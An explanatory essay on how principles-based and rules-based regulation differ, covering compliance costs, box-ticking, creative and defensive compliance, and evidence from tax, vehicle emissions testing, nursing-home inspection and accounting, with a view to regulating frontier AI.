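# Principles-based and rules-based regulation, defensive compliance, and the choice for frontier AI

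## What is the difference between a rule and a principle in regulation?

In regulation, a legislature or public agency (the regulator) issues binding commands, and firms or individuals who disobey face a penalty. The drafter of a command must decide how much to settle in advance. A rule tells a firm exactly what to do, such as fit a certain type of valve or file a form within 30 days. A principle states an aim, such as the fair treatment of customers, and leaves the firm to work out what that aim requires in its own business. Scholars and officials have argued over the choice for decades in fields including tax, accounting, food safety and nuclear power. They now argue over it for frontier AI, the general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable in existence.

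A rule specifies in advance what conduct the law requires or forbids, while a principle states an aim or a quality of conduct and leaves its application to case-by-case judgement. Legal scholars often call a principle a "standard". This can be confusing because engineers use "standard" for a technical specification, often a very exact one. Principles-based regulation starts from broad principles, and any detailed rules or guidance follow from them. The best-known example is the UK's former Financial Services Authority (FSA). Rules-based regulation relies mainly on detailed commands.

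### Two ways to control speed

Road speed is the usual example. A legislature that wants safe motorways can set a rule that forbids driving above 70 miles per hour, or a principle that tells motorists to drive at a reasonable speed. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a study for the UK government, compares the two by asking who decides what each requires, when they decide it, and how an enforcer checks compliance.

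With the 70 limit, the drafter decides in advance how fast is too fast. The driver only has to watch the speedometer, and a police officer with a radar gun can check compliance in a second. Neither needs to ask whether 70 was safe on that road in that weather. With "a reasonable speed", the driver has to decide what is reasonable from the traffic, the rain and the light. The officer, and perhaps a court, then judges the same facts again afterwards. That takes more skill than reading a radar gun and gives the officer far more discretion.

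It also exposes the driver to the risk that the regulator or a court will later read a principle differently from the person who tried to follow it. The legal scholar Julia Black calls this interpretive risk in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010).

The fixed limit also has a drawback, because the number never matches the aim exactly. A requirement is over-inclusive when it catches conduct that its aim gives no reason to catch, such as driving at 75 on a dry, straight, empty motorway at dawn when the limit is 70. It is under-inclusive when it allows conduct that its aim gives good reason to stop, such as driving at 69 in thick fog. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say that rules are often over-inclusive or under-inclusive and that principles are usually neither. This is nearly true by definition, since a principle that restates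 the aim can hardly miss it. The claim is less certain in practice, because the people who apply a principle can misjudge what it requires. A nervous driver may take a "reasonable" speed to mean 45, and a reckless one may take it to mean 95.

### Specificity comes in degrees

Many wordings are possible between the two speed commands, as they are for any duty. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, gives the example of a firm that buys and sells securities for customers. A short "bright-line" rule would require the firm to execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. A principle would require it to treat its customers fairly, with due regard to their interests. A detailed rule would keep the one-day deadline but define "customer" and "order" and list the circumstances in which the firm may take longer. The detailed rule can fit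 the regulator's aim better than the bright-line rule if the drafter picks the right conditions, but every list leaves gaps, and the firm has more to look up.

Black argues that a requirement is certain when the firm, the regulator and any tribunal understand it in the same way. Lawyers tend to assume that precise wording brings this certainty, but she agrees only up to a point, because as rules grow more precise they also grow more complex, and begin to leave gaps and to conflict. People can also share an understanding of a rule that is quite loosely worded. The rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, did not specify what proportion of its shares a company had to make available to the public, but the exchange expected at least 10 per cent, and the people who worked in that market knew it.

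Specificity is a property of individual requirements. Schuett and colleagues regard describing a whole regime by its specificity as an oversimplification. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a 2018 chapter from the US National Academies on safety regulation in hazardous industries, makes the same point, noting that one regime can contain hundreds of regulations of different designs. British road law has both a 70 mph speed limit and an offence of careless driving. The FSA put eleven principles at the head of a handbook that ran to several thousand pages. "Rules-based" and "principles-based" are therefore shorthand for the kind of requirement a regime mainly relies on.

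The balance between rules and principles can also change over time. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants, meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low. Schuett and colleagues recount that regulators turned towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and the industry still found them too burdensome. Regulators often move from principles to rules when nobody at first knows what good practice looks like and a consensus later forms.

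A requirement usually becomes more specific as it moves down the levels of the legal system. A statute may require that a product be safe. An agency's regulation may then name the hazards the maker has to test for, and a technical standard, from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, may set out the test. Standards are nominally voluntary, but under EU law a firm that follows a standard from an officially appointed body is presumed to have met the legal requirement behind it, so standards can supply much of the requirement's real content. A legislature that does not want to give a regulator discretion can instead write fine detail into the statute itself, as Black points out. Schuett and colleagues based their proposal for frontier AI on this scheme, asking how specific each safety duty should be and who should specify it.

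### Where the other labels fit

Writers on regulation also use the terms outcome-based, performance-based, goal-based and management-based regulation, but they disagree about what these mean. Decker treats "outcome-based" and "performance-based" as synonyms and groups both with "principles-based" and "standards-based" under goals-based regulation, because all of them specify what a firm must achieve and leave the method open. Some scholars he cites object that principles express moral values, such as fairness, while standards derive from policy objectives. Practitioners also make their own distinctions. The body that regulates solicitors in England and Wales, for example, uses "principles" for what underlies all its requirements and "outcomes" for what a solicitor must achieve in a particular context.

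The disagreement matters in practice for management-based regulation, which requires a firm to have its own process for finding and controlling risks and has the regulator oversee that process. Coglianese (2024), in *Rule Design*, describes how food regulators around the world require processors to analyse the hazards in their own operations and draw up plans to reduce them. Schuett and colleagues list "management-based" among the other names for principle-based regulation, but note that some scholars see real differences. Decker treats it as a separate category because inspectors check whether the firm has an adequate plan and follows it, and do not assess the results.

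The National Academies tried to clarify the vocabulary by classifying commands in two ways. A command can require an action (a means) or a result (an end), and it can address one link in the chain that leads to harm (micro) or the whole problem (macro). Together, these distinctions produce four types, and Coglianese attaches the everyday labels to them.

| | Requires an action | Requires a result |
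|---|---|---|
| One link in the chain | "Prescriptive": build the pipeline from a given grade of steel | "Performance-based": keep sulphur dioxide emissions under a set limit |
| The whole problem | "Management-based": analyse your own hazards, write a safety plan, revise it regularly | "General duty": keep the workplace free of recognised hazards |

A requirement can be flexible and still be specific, so this grid does not sort requirements by specificity. An emissions limit leaves the method entirely to the factory, but it is as exact as a speed limit, and a firm can game it in the same way. A management-based requirement is still an instruction, because the firm has to do the analysis.

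The everyday labels don't fit the grid well. The National Academies put "performance-based" in two cells because some professionals use it for management programmes as well as for measured results. They placed "goal-based regulation" beside management-based regulation, although Decker defines goals-based regulation by its attention to results. Goal-setting regimes help explain the confusion. A goal-setting regime sets a level or aim of safety and requires the operator to show how it will achieve this, often through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular use. Such a regime falls on both sides of the grid because the aim is a result and the duty to make the argument is an action.

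### The rulebook and the regulator

A rulebook's wording does not determine how the regulator behaves. Black distinguishes formal principles-based regulation, which concerns the text of the rulebook, from substantive principles-based regulation, which concerns what the regulator does. A regime is formally principles-based if principles dominate its rulebook, so that the detailed provisions derive from the principles and readers interpret the details in light of them.

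The substance of principles-based regulation consists of five practices, and a regime may have some or all of them. The regulator and firms talk repeatedly about what a requirement is for, and they settle disputes by its purpose. Enforcement begins with negotiation and becomes tougher if the firm does not respond. The regulator focuses on outcomes. Firms take more responsibility for deciding what to do. The regulator relies on firms' internal management systems to produce compliance, and it inspects those systems. Black calls a regime with both the form and the substance "full" principles-based regulation, and in 2008 she placed the FSA in that category, to an extent.

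British Columbia had the substance of principles-based regulation without the form. The Canadian province passed a principles-based securities law in 2004, but it never took effect, so the securities commission changed how it monitored and enforced the existing rules. Black cites American accounting as an example of the form without the substance. After the energy company Enron collapsed, UK accounting regulators escaped much of the political damage by presenting their own approach as principles-based. The legal scholar David Kershaw then compared the provisions that had applied to Enron with their UK counterparts and found almost identical principles and rules in both countries, though people applied them differently.

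Regulators often enforce rules that somebody else wrote, so the style of enforcement can differ from the style of the rules. The FSA, for instance, had wide powers to make rules, but EU legislation limited how far it could replace detail with principles. A regulator in that position can still apply detailed provisions flexibly, according to their purpose. Equally, a regulator or court can read a principle so rigidly, or punish mistakes so harshly and unpredictably, that firms come to treat it as a checklist. Black argues that principles cannot survive an enforcer who punishes every minor breach, because firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. If so, the effect of enacting principles depends partly on who enforces them and how.

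### Three ways to comply badly

In the study of regulation, "compliance" means more than obedience. The handbook *Regulatory Theory* uses the word for all the ways people and firms respond to regulation, in attitude as well as behaviour. Some of these responses satisfy the law on paper but do little to achieve its purpose.

Box-ticking means performing the listed steps without regard to whether they serve their purpose. For example, the purpose of Black's one-day rule is the fair treatment of customers. Suppose a customer asks a broker to sell 9,000 shares in a small company, and selling so many in a day will push the price down. A clerk who sells them all before the close, because the procedure sets a one-day limit and the form has a box for it, is box-ticking.

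Suppose instead that the broker wants to avoid the deadline. It combines several customers' small orders into a block of more than 10,000, which the rule does not cover, and executes the block when it likes. This is creative compliance, which means arranging conduct to satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

The broker may instead have every customer sign an acknowledgement that timing can affect the price, and file a lawyer's memo approving its procedures, while handling orders exactly as before. The papers are meant to protect the broker if a customer complains or an investigator calls. Such work is called defensive compliance. A firm does it by choice to protect itself or its staff from blame, whether or not it lowers the risk.

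The three differ in whether the person is attending to the list, the loophole or the prospect of blame, though the outward act can be identical. The clerk's quick sale would be defensive if the clerk knew it would hurt the customer and went ahead because nobody loses a job for following the procedure. Outsiders can therefore easily allege defensive compliance but will struggle to measure it. Box-ticking can happen even without a detailed rule. Coglianese warns that firms under management-based regulation may analyse their risks only as a formality.

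Writers on corporate crime use a related but narrower idea. Haugh (2017), in *The Criminalization of Compliance*, argues that American corporate compliance began as self-regulation and has become a multi-billion-dollar effort to keep criminal investigators and prosecutors away. Li Huang uses the term "defensive compliance" for the role of compliance programmes in reducing a company's criminal liability and punishment. The wider sense also covers staff who fear their own superiors more than any prosecutor. An example from the International Compliance Association's *The theatre of compliance* fits this wider sense. Executives approve a statement that the firm accepts no compliance risk. Everyone in the room knows this is impossible, but they approve it because it sounds rigorous and will protect them if something goes wrong.

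## When is a detailed rule cheaper than an open principle?

Someone has to work out what any requirement means for a particular firm in a particular situation. The drafter of a rule does most of this work once, in advance, while firms and judges applying a principle do it each time. The legal economist Louis Kaplow based his economic comparison of the two forms on this difference in timing in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992).

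Kaplow follows a requirement through three stages. First, someone drafts it. To write a rule on the disposal of a chemical, the drafter has to research how toxic the chemical is and what safe disposal costs, then decide what to require. A principle that tells firms to dispose of chemicals with reasonable care leaves these questions open, so it takes little work to write. Next, firms decide what to do, and many of them pay for advice. Their lawyers can look up a rule, but under a principle they have to predict what a court would think reasonable. Finally, an official or judge decides whether a firm broke the law. Under a rule, that mostly means establishing the facts, but under a principle the judge also has to settle what the law required, and may need to hear experts on the toxicology questions the drafter left open.

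A rule therefore costs more at the start and less each time somebody uses it, so the choice depends heavily on how often people will use it. Most uses never reach a court. Thousands of taxpayers may take advice on a provision for every one who litigates it, so a detailed rule can be worth the expense even if judges rarely see it.

Cheaper legal advice also leads more people to find out what the law requires and comply with it. Under a principle, advice costs more, so some people skip it and guess.

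### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a principle costs 100 to write and 10 per application. An application occurs whenever a firm takes advice on the requirement or an official decides a case under it. The rule costs 900 more to write but saves 9 per application, so it is cheaper overall if there are more than 100 applications.

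| Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,020 | 300 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,100 |

Frequent use makes a rule cheaper than a principle only if the applications are alike. Suppose 300 applications are spread evenly across ten different activities, each needing its own rule. The ten rules cost 10,000 to write and 300 to apply, a total of 10,300, while a single principle covering all ten activities costs 3,100 in total. If all 300 applications came from one activity, a single rule would cost 1,300 to write and apply.

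Whether a detailed rule saves effort depends on how many similar cases arise, not on how many firms it covers. Road accidents are common, but the combination of road, weather, traffic and what each driver could see varies so much that any particular combination is rare. If a drafter tried to settle them all in advance, most of the work would go into situations that never arise, so courts judge most accidents by a principle, reasonable care. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, but each may have to apply the same duty many times, so similar cases could still be common.

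The table also assumes that the rule never becomes obsolete. Suppose instead that technical change forces the regulator to rewrite it, at a cost of 1,000 each time, while the principle stays the same. Each application of the rule saves 9, so firms and officials must apply each new version about 111 times before the savings cover the cost of the rewrite. At 50 applications a year, that takes a little over two years. Over ten years, the principle costs 5,100 and a rule that never needs rewriting costs 1,500, but a rule rewritten every year costs 10,500.

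A regulator can also start with a principle and write the rule later, after learning from early cases what it should contain. Suppose the first 30 cases under the principle cost 400, including drafting the principle, and the regulator learns enough from them to write the rule for 400 instead of 1,000. If 470 more applications follow, the total is 1,270, compared with 1,500 for writing the rule at the outset. Waiting adds 370 in costs, 100 for the principle and 9 more for each of the 30 cases than under a rule. It is worthwhile only if what the regulator learns cuts the cost of writing the rule by more than 370 or prevents a rewrite.

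Early cases help other firms only if someone publishes the reasons for each decision. A firm in the same position can then look up the answer, so the published decision in effect serves as a rule on that point.

### Diver's three tests

The totals so far do not account for how well the drafter words the requirement. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, a 1983 paper by the legal scholar Colin Diver, proposed three tests of wording. A rule is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning that everyone in the relevant community accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without too much difficulty. It is congruent if it produces the behaviour its author wanted.

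Diver applied the tests to the retirement of airline pilots. The aim, roughly, is for pilots to stop flying when the accidents they risk causing would cost more than training their replacements. He compared three drafts of a rule.

| Nobody may pilot an airliner... | Transparency | Accessibility | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| after their sixtieth birthday | High | High | Low, because it grounds many fit pilots and may let some unfit ones fly |
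| if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident | Low | Looks high, but the judgement may take many inquiries | Looks high, but depends on how people read "unreasonable" |
| if tables combining age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on disqualify them | High | Low | Possibly high |

Fixing one weakness in a rule tends to create another. A drafter who keeps the age limit but exempts unusually fit pilots must then define fitness. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while a test such as running five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Medical tables might identify the right pilots, but they take much more work to apply.

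The second draft is no easier to fix. Listing factors such as age, alertness and experience adds little transparency if nobody knows how much weight each one carries. If the drafter specifies the weights, the result is close to the third draft.

Diver warned that a rule's transparency can't be judged from its wording alone. If pilots and inspectors all understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the first two drafts would be equally transparent, much as participants in the AIM market understood its unwritten 10 per cent. He suggested asking a sample of the people subject to a rule to apply it to hypothetical cases. Agreement among them would measure transparency, agreement with the rule's author would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. He thought even these measures would be expensive and imperfect proxies.

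The medical tables also illustrate Kaplow's distinction between how detailed a requirement is and when someone settles its content. With more work, a drafter could write every relevant fact into a rule, and a hurried official could apply "unreasonable risk" by looking only at the pilot's date of birth. People who complain that rules fit badly often overlook this and compare a simple rule, such as the age limit, with a principle that a judge applies to all the relevant facts.

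### Four American agencies

Diver decided how precise a rule should be by weighing its effects on compliance, its over- and under-inclusiveness, the cost of making it and the cost of applying it. He loosely adapted this list from Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) and applied it to four US agencies.

Two US agencies illustrate the argument that detailed rules make more sense when there are more cases to decide. The Social Security Administration received 1.23 million applications for disability insurance in 1981. Officials in fifty state agencies made the initial decisions, and about 700 judges heard appeals. In 1978 the agency had replaced much of their discretion with a grid that gives a result of "disabled" or "not disabled" for each combination of physical capacity, age, education and work experience. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national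 banks, received only about 120 applications a year in the 1970s and decided them centrally, using loosely worded factors such as the quality of the management and the needs of the community.

Diver defended both the precise grid and the vague banking criteria, though each had drawbacks. The grid puts some claimants in the wrong category. He thought this tolerable because most of the mistakes seemed to fall near the dividing line, where an error does less harm than it would for a healthy malingerer or a person who cannot move. In banking, a Senate committee's staff complained that the Comptroller's reviewers often disagreed and that vague criteria invited charges of favouritism. But staff economists had made little progress in modelling the economic effects of a new bank, so under a precise rule the Comptroller would probably have chosen the wrong banks.

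When the Federal Aviation Administration adopted a rule in 1959 grounding airline pilots at 60, it expected only 80 pilots to reach that age by 1962, so the frequency of cases alone does not explain why it chose a rule. It chose an age limit largely because it had no better way to decide when a pilot should stop flying. Two decades later, a National Institutes of Health panel found no convincing medical evidence for 60 or any other age, but it also found no test that predicted a pilot's decline well enough to replace the limit. A principle would have let examiners consider more information about each pilot, but the information they needed did not exist. Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007 but kept a fixed limit.

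Diver thought the Immigration and Naturalization Service was wrong to leave its discretion over permanent residence so loosely defined. In fiscal year 1977 it received 90,450 applications from foreign visitors who wanted to become permanent residents, and each decision rested partly on that discretion. An earlier study had found that the service eventually reversed more than 90 per cent of the refusals that applicants appealed. In 1979 the service proposed a modest list of factors for and against an applicant, but it withdrew the list in 1981, arguing that nobody could foresee everything that might be relevant. With so many cases and appeals, clearer criteria would probably have been worth the effort of writing them.

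Diver based these judgements on rough figures. He did not calculate the total cost of a rule and a principle for any of the four agencies, so the cases illustrate the argument from frequency more than they test it.

### Who pays

An agency may choose the form that costs more overall because other people bear much of the cost. In the worked example, suppose the regulator pays for the drafting but only a tenth of the cost of each application, while firms pay the rest. The rule now saves the regulator only 0.9 per application, so the regulator's break-even point rises from 100 applications to 1,000. Between 100 and 1,000 applications, the regulator saves money by choosing a principle, even though the principle costs society more. Diver used similar reasoning to explain why legislatures, which leave enforcement to others, so often write in open-ended language.

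An agency that pays for its own inspectors and cares less about costs to firms or workers may also be biased toward fixed rules that are easy to enforce, even if they fit badly. Soon after its creation, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration turned thousands of voluntary industry guidelines into binding requirements. Diver notes that only much later did the agency begin to deal with the rules that plainly didn't fit.

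### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example leaves out firms' efforts to get around the law, whether it is written as a rule or a principle. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives tax law as a case where people devise schemes to escape simple commands, so some complexity may be unavoidable. Closing each loophole requires another rewrite at a cost of 1,000, and the longer rule then costs more than 1 to apply. Technical change makes a rule obsolete at its own pace, but avoidance can start the day the rule appears, and firms will put more effort into it the more they stand to gain.

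The price of 1,000 also applies only if the regulator can buy the knowledge it needs. Often the firms have that knowledge, and they may have reason to withhold it or to exaggerate the cost of a strict rule. A principle partly solves this problem, because firms have to act before the regulator sets specific requirements, and their choices reveal something about what precautions cost. But a firm that knows the regulator is watching may take fewer precautions to make them look expensive. An honest firm can also lose money if it guesses the eventual requirement wrongly and has to rebuild its systems.

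The largest omission is the harm that a badly fitting rule fails to prevent. Suppose one application of the rule in every 100 allows a harm of 900 that the principle would have prevented. That averages 9 per application, which cancels the rule's entire saving, so the rule never recovers its extra drafting cost, however often firms use it. If a single failure could cost millions, drafting costs hardly matter, and the better form is whichever makes such failures rarer. That will not always be the principle, because firms can misjudge what it requires.

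Severe harms also undermine the plan of starting with a principle and learning from cases. A regulator can learn a good deal from thirty disputes over small losses, and those losses are bearable. It may learn as much from a catastrophe, but only after the damage that the rule should have prevented. Until then, the regulator has no cases of the kind it most needs, and a clean record is weak evidence that precautions are working, since good luck would also produce it.

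## Do detailed rules cause box-ticking and loophole-hunting?

Critics say that detailed rules lead firms to follow the wording of a rule and neglect its purpose. They give three reasons. A rule is only a proxy for its purpose, so some conduct that defeats the purpose remains legal. Firms can find that conduct because they can read the rule and know their own business. An inspector who checks only the wording will pass both a firm that serves the purpose and one that merely complies with the wording. Complying with the wording alone usually costs less, so the second firm gains a competitive advantage.

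The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third depends on whether the inspector can look past the letter of the rule, and the argument also assumes that the firm wants the advantage. Box-ticking requires fewer conditions, because people with a long list and little time can fall into it without looking for a loophole.

In the UK government study, Decker found little research that systematically compared the two approaches. Most of the useful evidence comes from tax, vehicle emissions, nursing homes and company accounts.

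### Creative compliance

Doreen McBarnet, a socio-legal scholar who interviewed lawyers, accountants and officials about tax avoidance, describes four responses to a tax bill in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001). People may pay willingly, pay with complaints, or hide the money. If they can afford good lawyers, they may also rearrange their affairs so that, on paper, the tax does not apply. This last response, creative compliance, appeals to taxpayers because they can defend it as legal. Even if a court rejects the scheme, they usually avoid the penalties and stigma of fraud.

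Creative compliers look for gaps, exemptions and exact thresholds. UK employers, for example, pay national insurance contributions on wages. Financial firms began to pay part of salaries in shares, which the charge did not cover and staff could sell at once. When the government extended the charge to anything traded on a recognised exchange, firms switched to paying in fine wine.

McBarnet and Whelan's best-known example is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, a company was a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half its equity or controlled the composition of its board. A parent that wanted to keep risky borrowing out of its accounts could set up a company with two classes of shares, keep one class and give the other to its bank. Each held half the equity and appointed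 half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. The parent could therefore win every board vote, but because the company met neither test, its debts stayed out of the parent's accounts.

Parliament responded in 1989 with a broader definition, based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Legislators refused to define control further because more detail could help companies design new schemes. Companies then formed 50-50 joint ventures and argued that neither partner exercised control, which kept the ventures' debts out of both partners' accounts.

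Tax advisers adapted to principles too. In the 1980s UK courts began to judge artificial tax schemes by their substance. In the leading case, *Ramsay*, the judges remarked that the transactions had no business purpose and were over by lunchtime. Advisers treated these reasons as a new set of rules. They designed later schemes to last longer and gave them a business purpose, which they recorded in the minutes.

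McBarnet concludes that creative compliance has two causes, the law's wording and the attitude that law is raw material. Rigid definitions make creative compliance easier, but changing the wording alone will not stop people with that attitude. Black concludes that detailed rules need principles behind them to catch firms that exploit the gaps.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to keep their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, under a limit in a laboratory test. Some of the engines could not meet the strict US limit without losing performance, according to Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions*. So Volkswagen programmed them to run cleanly during the test and to emit more on the road.

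The Volkswagen case fits the three premises closely. Emissions in the laboratory were a proxy for emissions on the road. A test has to follow a fixed procedure for its results to be comparable, so engineers could program the car's computer to behave differently outside the test. This let the company sell buyers a responsive car that looked clean to regulators who relied on the laboratory. Volkswagen evaded the limit for seven years, as The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* notes.

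*The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) traces the trick to American makers of heavy truck engines in the 1990s. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that the emissions test for these engines averaged results from more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but on the road their computers changed the settings to improve fuel economy and responsiveness. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued in 1998, and the makers agreed to pay $83 million, then the agency's largest enforcement settlement.

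Volkswagen went beyond creative compliance, because US law also prohibited devices that defeat emission controls in normal driving. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash report a $14.7 billion judgment against the company.

Advocates of flexible regulation often recommend that regulators set the results firms must achieve and let firms choose the method. The emissions limit did this, and the freedom to choose a method let the engineers design for the test. Such a limit is still a rule, but the weak point was how compliance was tested. A regulator could keep the same limit and measure cars on the road without warning, which would make the test much harder to game.

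### Two countries' nursing homes

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared nursing-home inspection in Australia and the United States. Australia adopted 31 broad standards in 1987, including ones for a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. By 1986, American inspectors had more than 500 federal standards, and with state rules added, most inspectors were checking over a thousand. The Braithwaites at first found the Australian standards embarrassing. They assumed that two inspectors would rarely agree on what was homelike.

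To find out, they placed an experienced nurse in each of 50 Australian homes at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team did not discuss the standards during the visit, and each rated every standard on a three-point scale from "met" to "urgent action required". The nurse's and the team's total scores for the homes had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. They gave the same rating for the homelike environment in 88 per cent of homes.

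American studies found much less agreement. In 20 homes in a Wisconsin project, state and federal inspectors cited 437 deficiencies between them but agreed on only 8 per cent. In 21 Tennessee homes, a second team arrived a day after the first and cited only a quarter of the regulations the first had cited. The highest agreement in the American studies was in 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts, where two teams visited at the same time and agreed on 58 per cent of the deficiencies.

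These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the Australian figures count agreement that a home has passed and the American ones do not. Suppose two American teams each cite 20 of 500 standards, and five of the standards they cite are the same. They agree on only 14 per cent of the 35 standards that either team cited, but on 94 per cent of all 500. The Braithwaites partly answer this objection by pointing out that fewer than half the homes passed 12 of the 31 Australian standards, and that the nurse and the team agreed on failures as often as on passes. Australian inspectors therefore probably did agree more, but how much more is unknown. The Braithwaites concede that the samples were small and that their conclusion may be wrong. They also suspected serious inconsistency between Australian states, which their study did not measure.

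Their explanation comes from watching 103 inspections in the two countries. No American inspector could keep hundreds of standards in mind, and one said that inspectors used about 10 per cent of them repeatedly. Teams formed a general view of the home, looked for standards under which they could cite the problems they had noticed, and ticked "met" for the rest without checking. One team thought a home's dietary problems looked too serious to examine in the time available, so it left them until a dietician could come. The form was due before then, and the team passed the home on every dietary standard. The long list also gave inspectors more discretion, since they could cite one problem under a minor standard, a major one or both.

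Detailed instructions could even count against inspectors who were more thorough. In New York, one inspector watched staff treat a bedsore and found that it was getting worse. The protocol required only checking the patient's chart, so evaluators recorded the inspector's extra work as a departure from it. Managers also learned to prepare for the protocols, and one administrator said that "you can achieve paper compliance without real compliance."

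The study does not isolate the effect of precise wording, because the two systems also differed in the number of standards and in how inspectors used them. Australian teams had to discuss the evidence on each standard and explain their ratings to the home's managers, and 93 per cent of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. In an American pilot study, professionals who rated nine homes on just 11 criteria achieved a reliability of 0.78, which suggests that a short list helps in the United States too. Nobody has tested how well inspectors would agree if a regulator wrote 31 precise rules.

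Inspectors can also agree with one another and still miss the worst problems. American inspectors systematically checked how staff gave out medicines, and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more. Australian inspectors agreed with one another but missed such errors, because their procedure did not require this check.

### Auditors and finance chiefs

Accounting allows a closer comparison, because some standards contain exact thresholds and others do not. The US standard on leases required a company to treat a lease much like a purchase if it covered at least 75 per cent of the asset's expected life. For a machine expected to last 20 years, the threshold was 15 years, so a company could write a lease one month shorter to avoid meeting it. Accountants call this kind of contract design "structuring the transaction".

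For *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) surveyed 253 auditors at one large firm. The auditors recalled 515 cases in which they believed a client was trying to manage its earnings, that is, to bend the accounts towards a desired result. *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) reports how often the auditors made the client correct the accounts.

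| | Not structured | Structured | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise standard | 115 of 292 (39%) | 7 of 21 (33%) | 122 of 313 (39%) |
| Precise standard | 97 of 156 (62%) | 7 of 46 (15%) | 104 of 202 (51%) |

Overall, auditors corrected a larger share of the attempts under precise standards. They could cite the rule to insist on a correction unless the client had structured the transaction to fit it. In that case the client could cite the rule, and the auditor usually gave way, even where the standard warned that its criteria did not apply in every case. Clients also structured transactions more often when the standard gave them an exact threshold to meet. Structured transactions made up 23 per cent of the attempts under precise standards and 7 per cent under imprecise ones.

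The survey covers only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered. They may not have recognized a very well structured deal as an attempt, so the figures can't show which kind of standard leads to more manipulation in total.

Most of the experiments in Nelson's review count against vague standards. In a 1994 experiment by the accounting researcher Trompeter, audit partners were more willing to accept a client's flattering accounting treatment when the standard was less precise. But most of these experiments gave auditors a reason to please the client. In others, auditors read the same vague wording more cautiously when the client exposed them to a high risk of lawsuits.

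Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, tested chief financial officers, who prepare the accounts. They gave them either a more or a less precise standard, and either a strong or a weak audit committee, the part of the board that oversees financial reporting. Under the less precise standard, the officers agreed more with one another and were less likely to report aggressively. The committee's strength made no difference under that standard, but under the more precise one, a strong committee made aggressive reporting less likely.

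These findings are compatible with the earlier experiments because auditors and finance chiefs are on opposite sides of the argument. A vague standard gives an auditor less to cite when a client applies pressure, but it also leaves the client unsure that any arrangement is safe. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much each side fears being wrong, and that fear can also make firms too cautious.

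Later evidence from real accounts gives some support to principles-based standards. *Principles versus rules based standards* (2024) examines ASC 606, a more principles-based US standard on when companies may record revenue, and reports a significant improvement in accounting quality after companies adopted it. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because other things may have changed at the same time.

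### Where detailed rules do better

Defenders of detailed rules reply that a list helps when its author knows the right steps and its reader does not. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, tested this with tasks that included editing a document. Where participants needed guidance, specific instructions led to better work than vague ones. The improvement went beyond what the instructions required, whereas people who were merely ticking boxes would have stopped at the listed items. The result may not apply to a firm that could profit by doing less.

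Some reformers want fixed minimum rules for the same reason. The Health Foundation recounts how the barrister Robert Francis called for "fundamental standards" in English healthcare that people could easily look up and that no care should fall below. He also wanted vigorous enforcement.

Clear rules can also restrain firms that would abuse discretion. Black cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, who says officials can negotiate over principles with a firm that knows its duties and wants to meet them, but do better with bright-line rules against a firm that neither knows nor cares. Creative compliers fit neither description because they are well informed but badly motivated, and they can use a bright line to see exactly how far they can go. Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* describes a mathematical model by Gao, Sapra and Xue in which principles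 work better when there is good evidence about a company's accounts. When the evidence is weak, rules work better because managers could otherwise manipulate the result.

Experiments give mixed support to another defence of rules, that they protect firms from arbitrary officials. Girvan (2016), in *Wise Restraints?*, found that learning legal rules reduced the effect of stereotypes on people's decisions in legal cases, while learning open standards did not. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes each to decide a realistic car-accident case under either a rule or a standard. They found at best weak evidence that the rule constrained the judges more. The American nursing-home inspectors had so many rules to choose from that the rules hardly constrained them.

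### How much is the fault of enforcement?

Rules themselves cause some of the trouble. An exact threshold lets a firm know how far it can go without breaking the rule, and the auditors' survey suggests that firms take advantage of this. A very long list of rules overloads the people who have to apply it, however conscientious they are. But whether a firm benefits from the gap between a rule and its purpose depends largely on whether anyone checks more than the paperwork. In the 2011 experiment, finance chiefs working under a precise standard behaved better when a strong committee was overseeing them.

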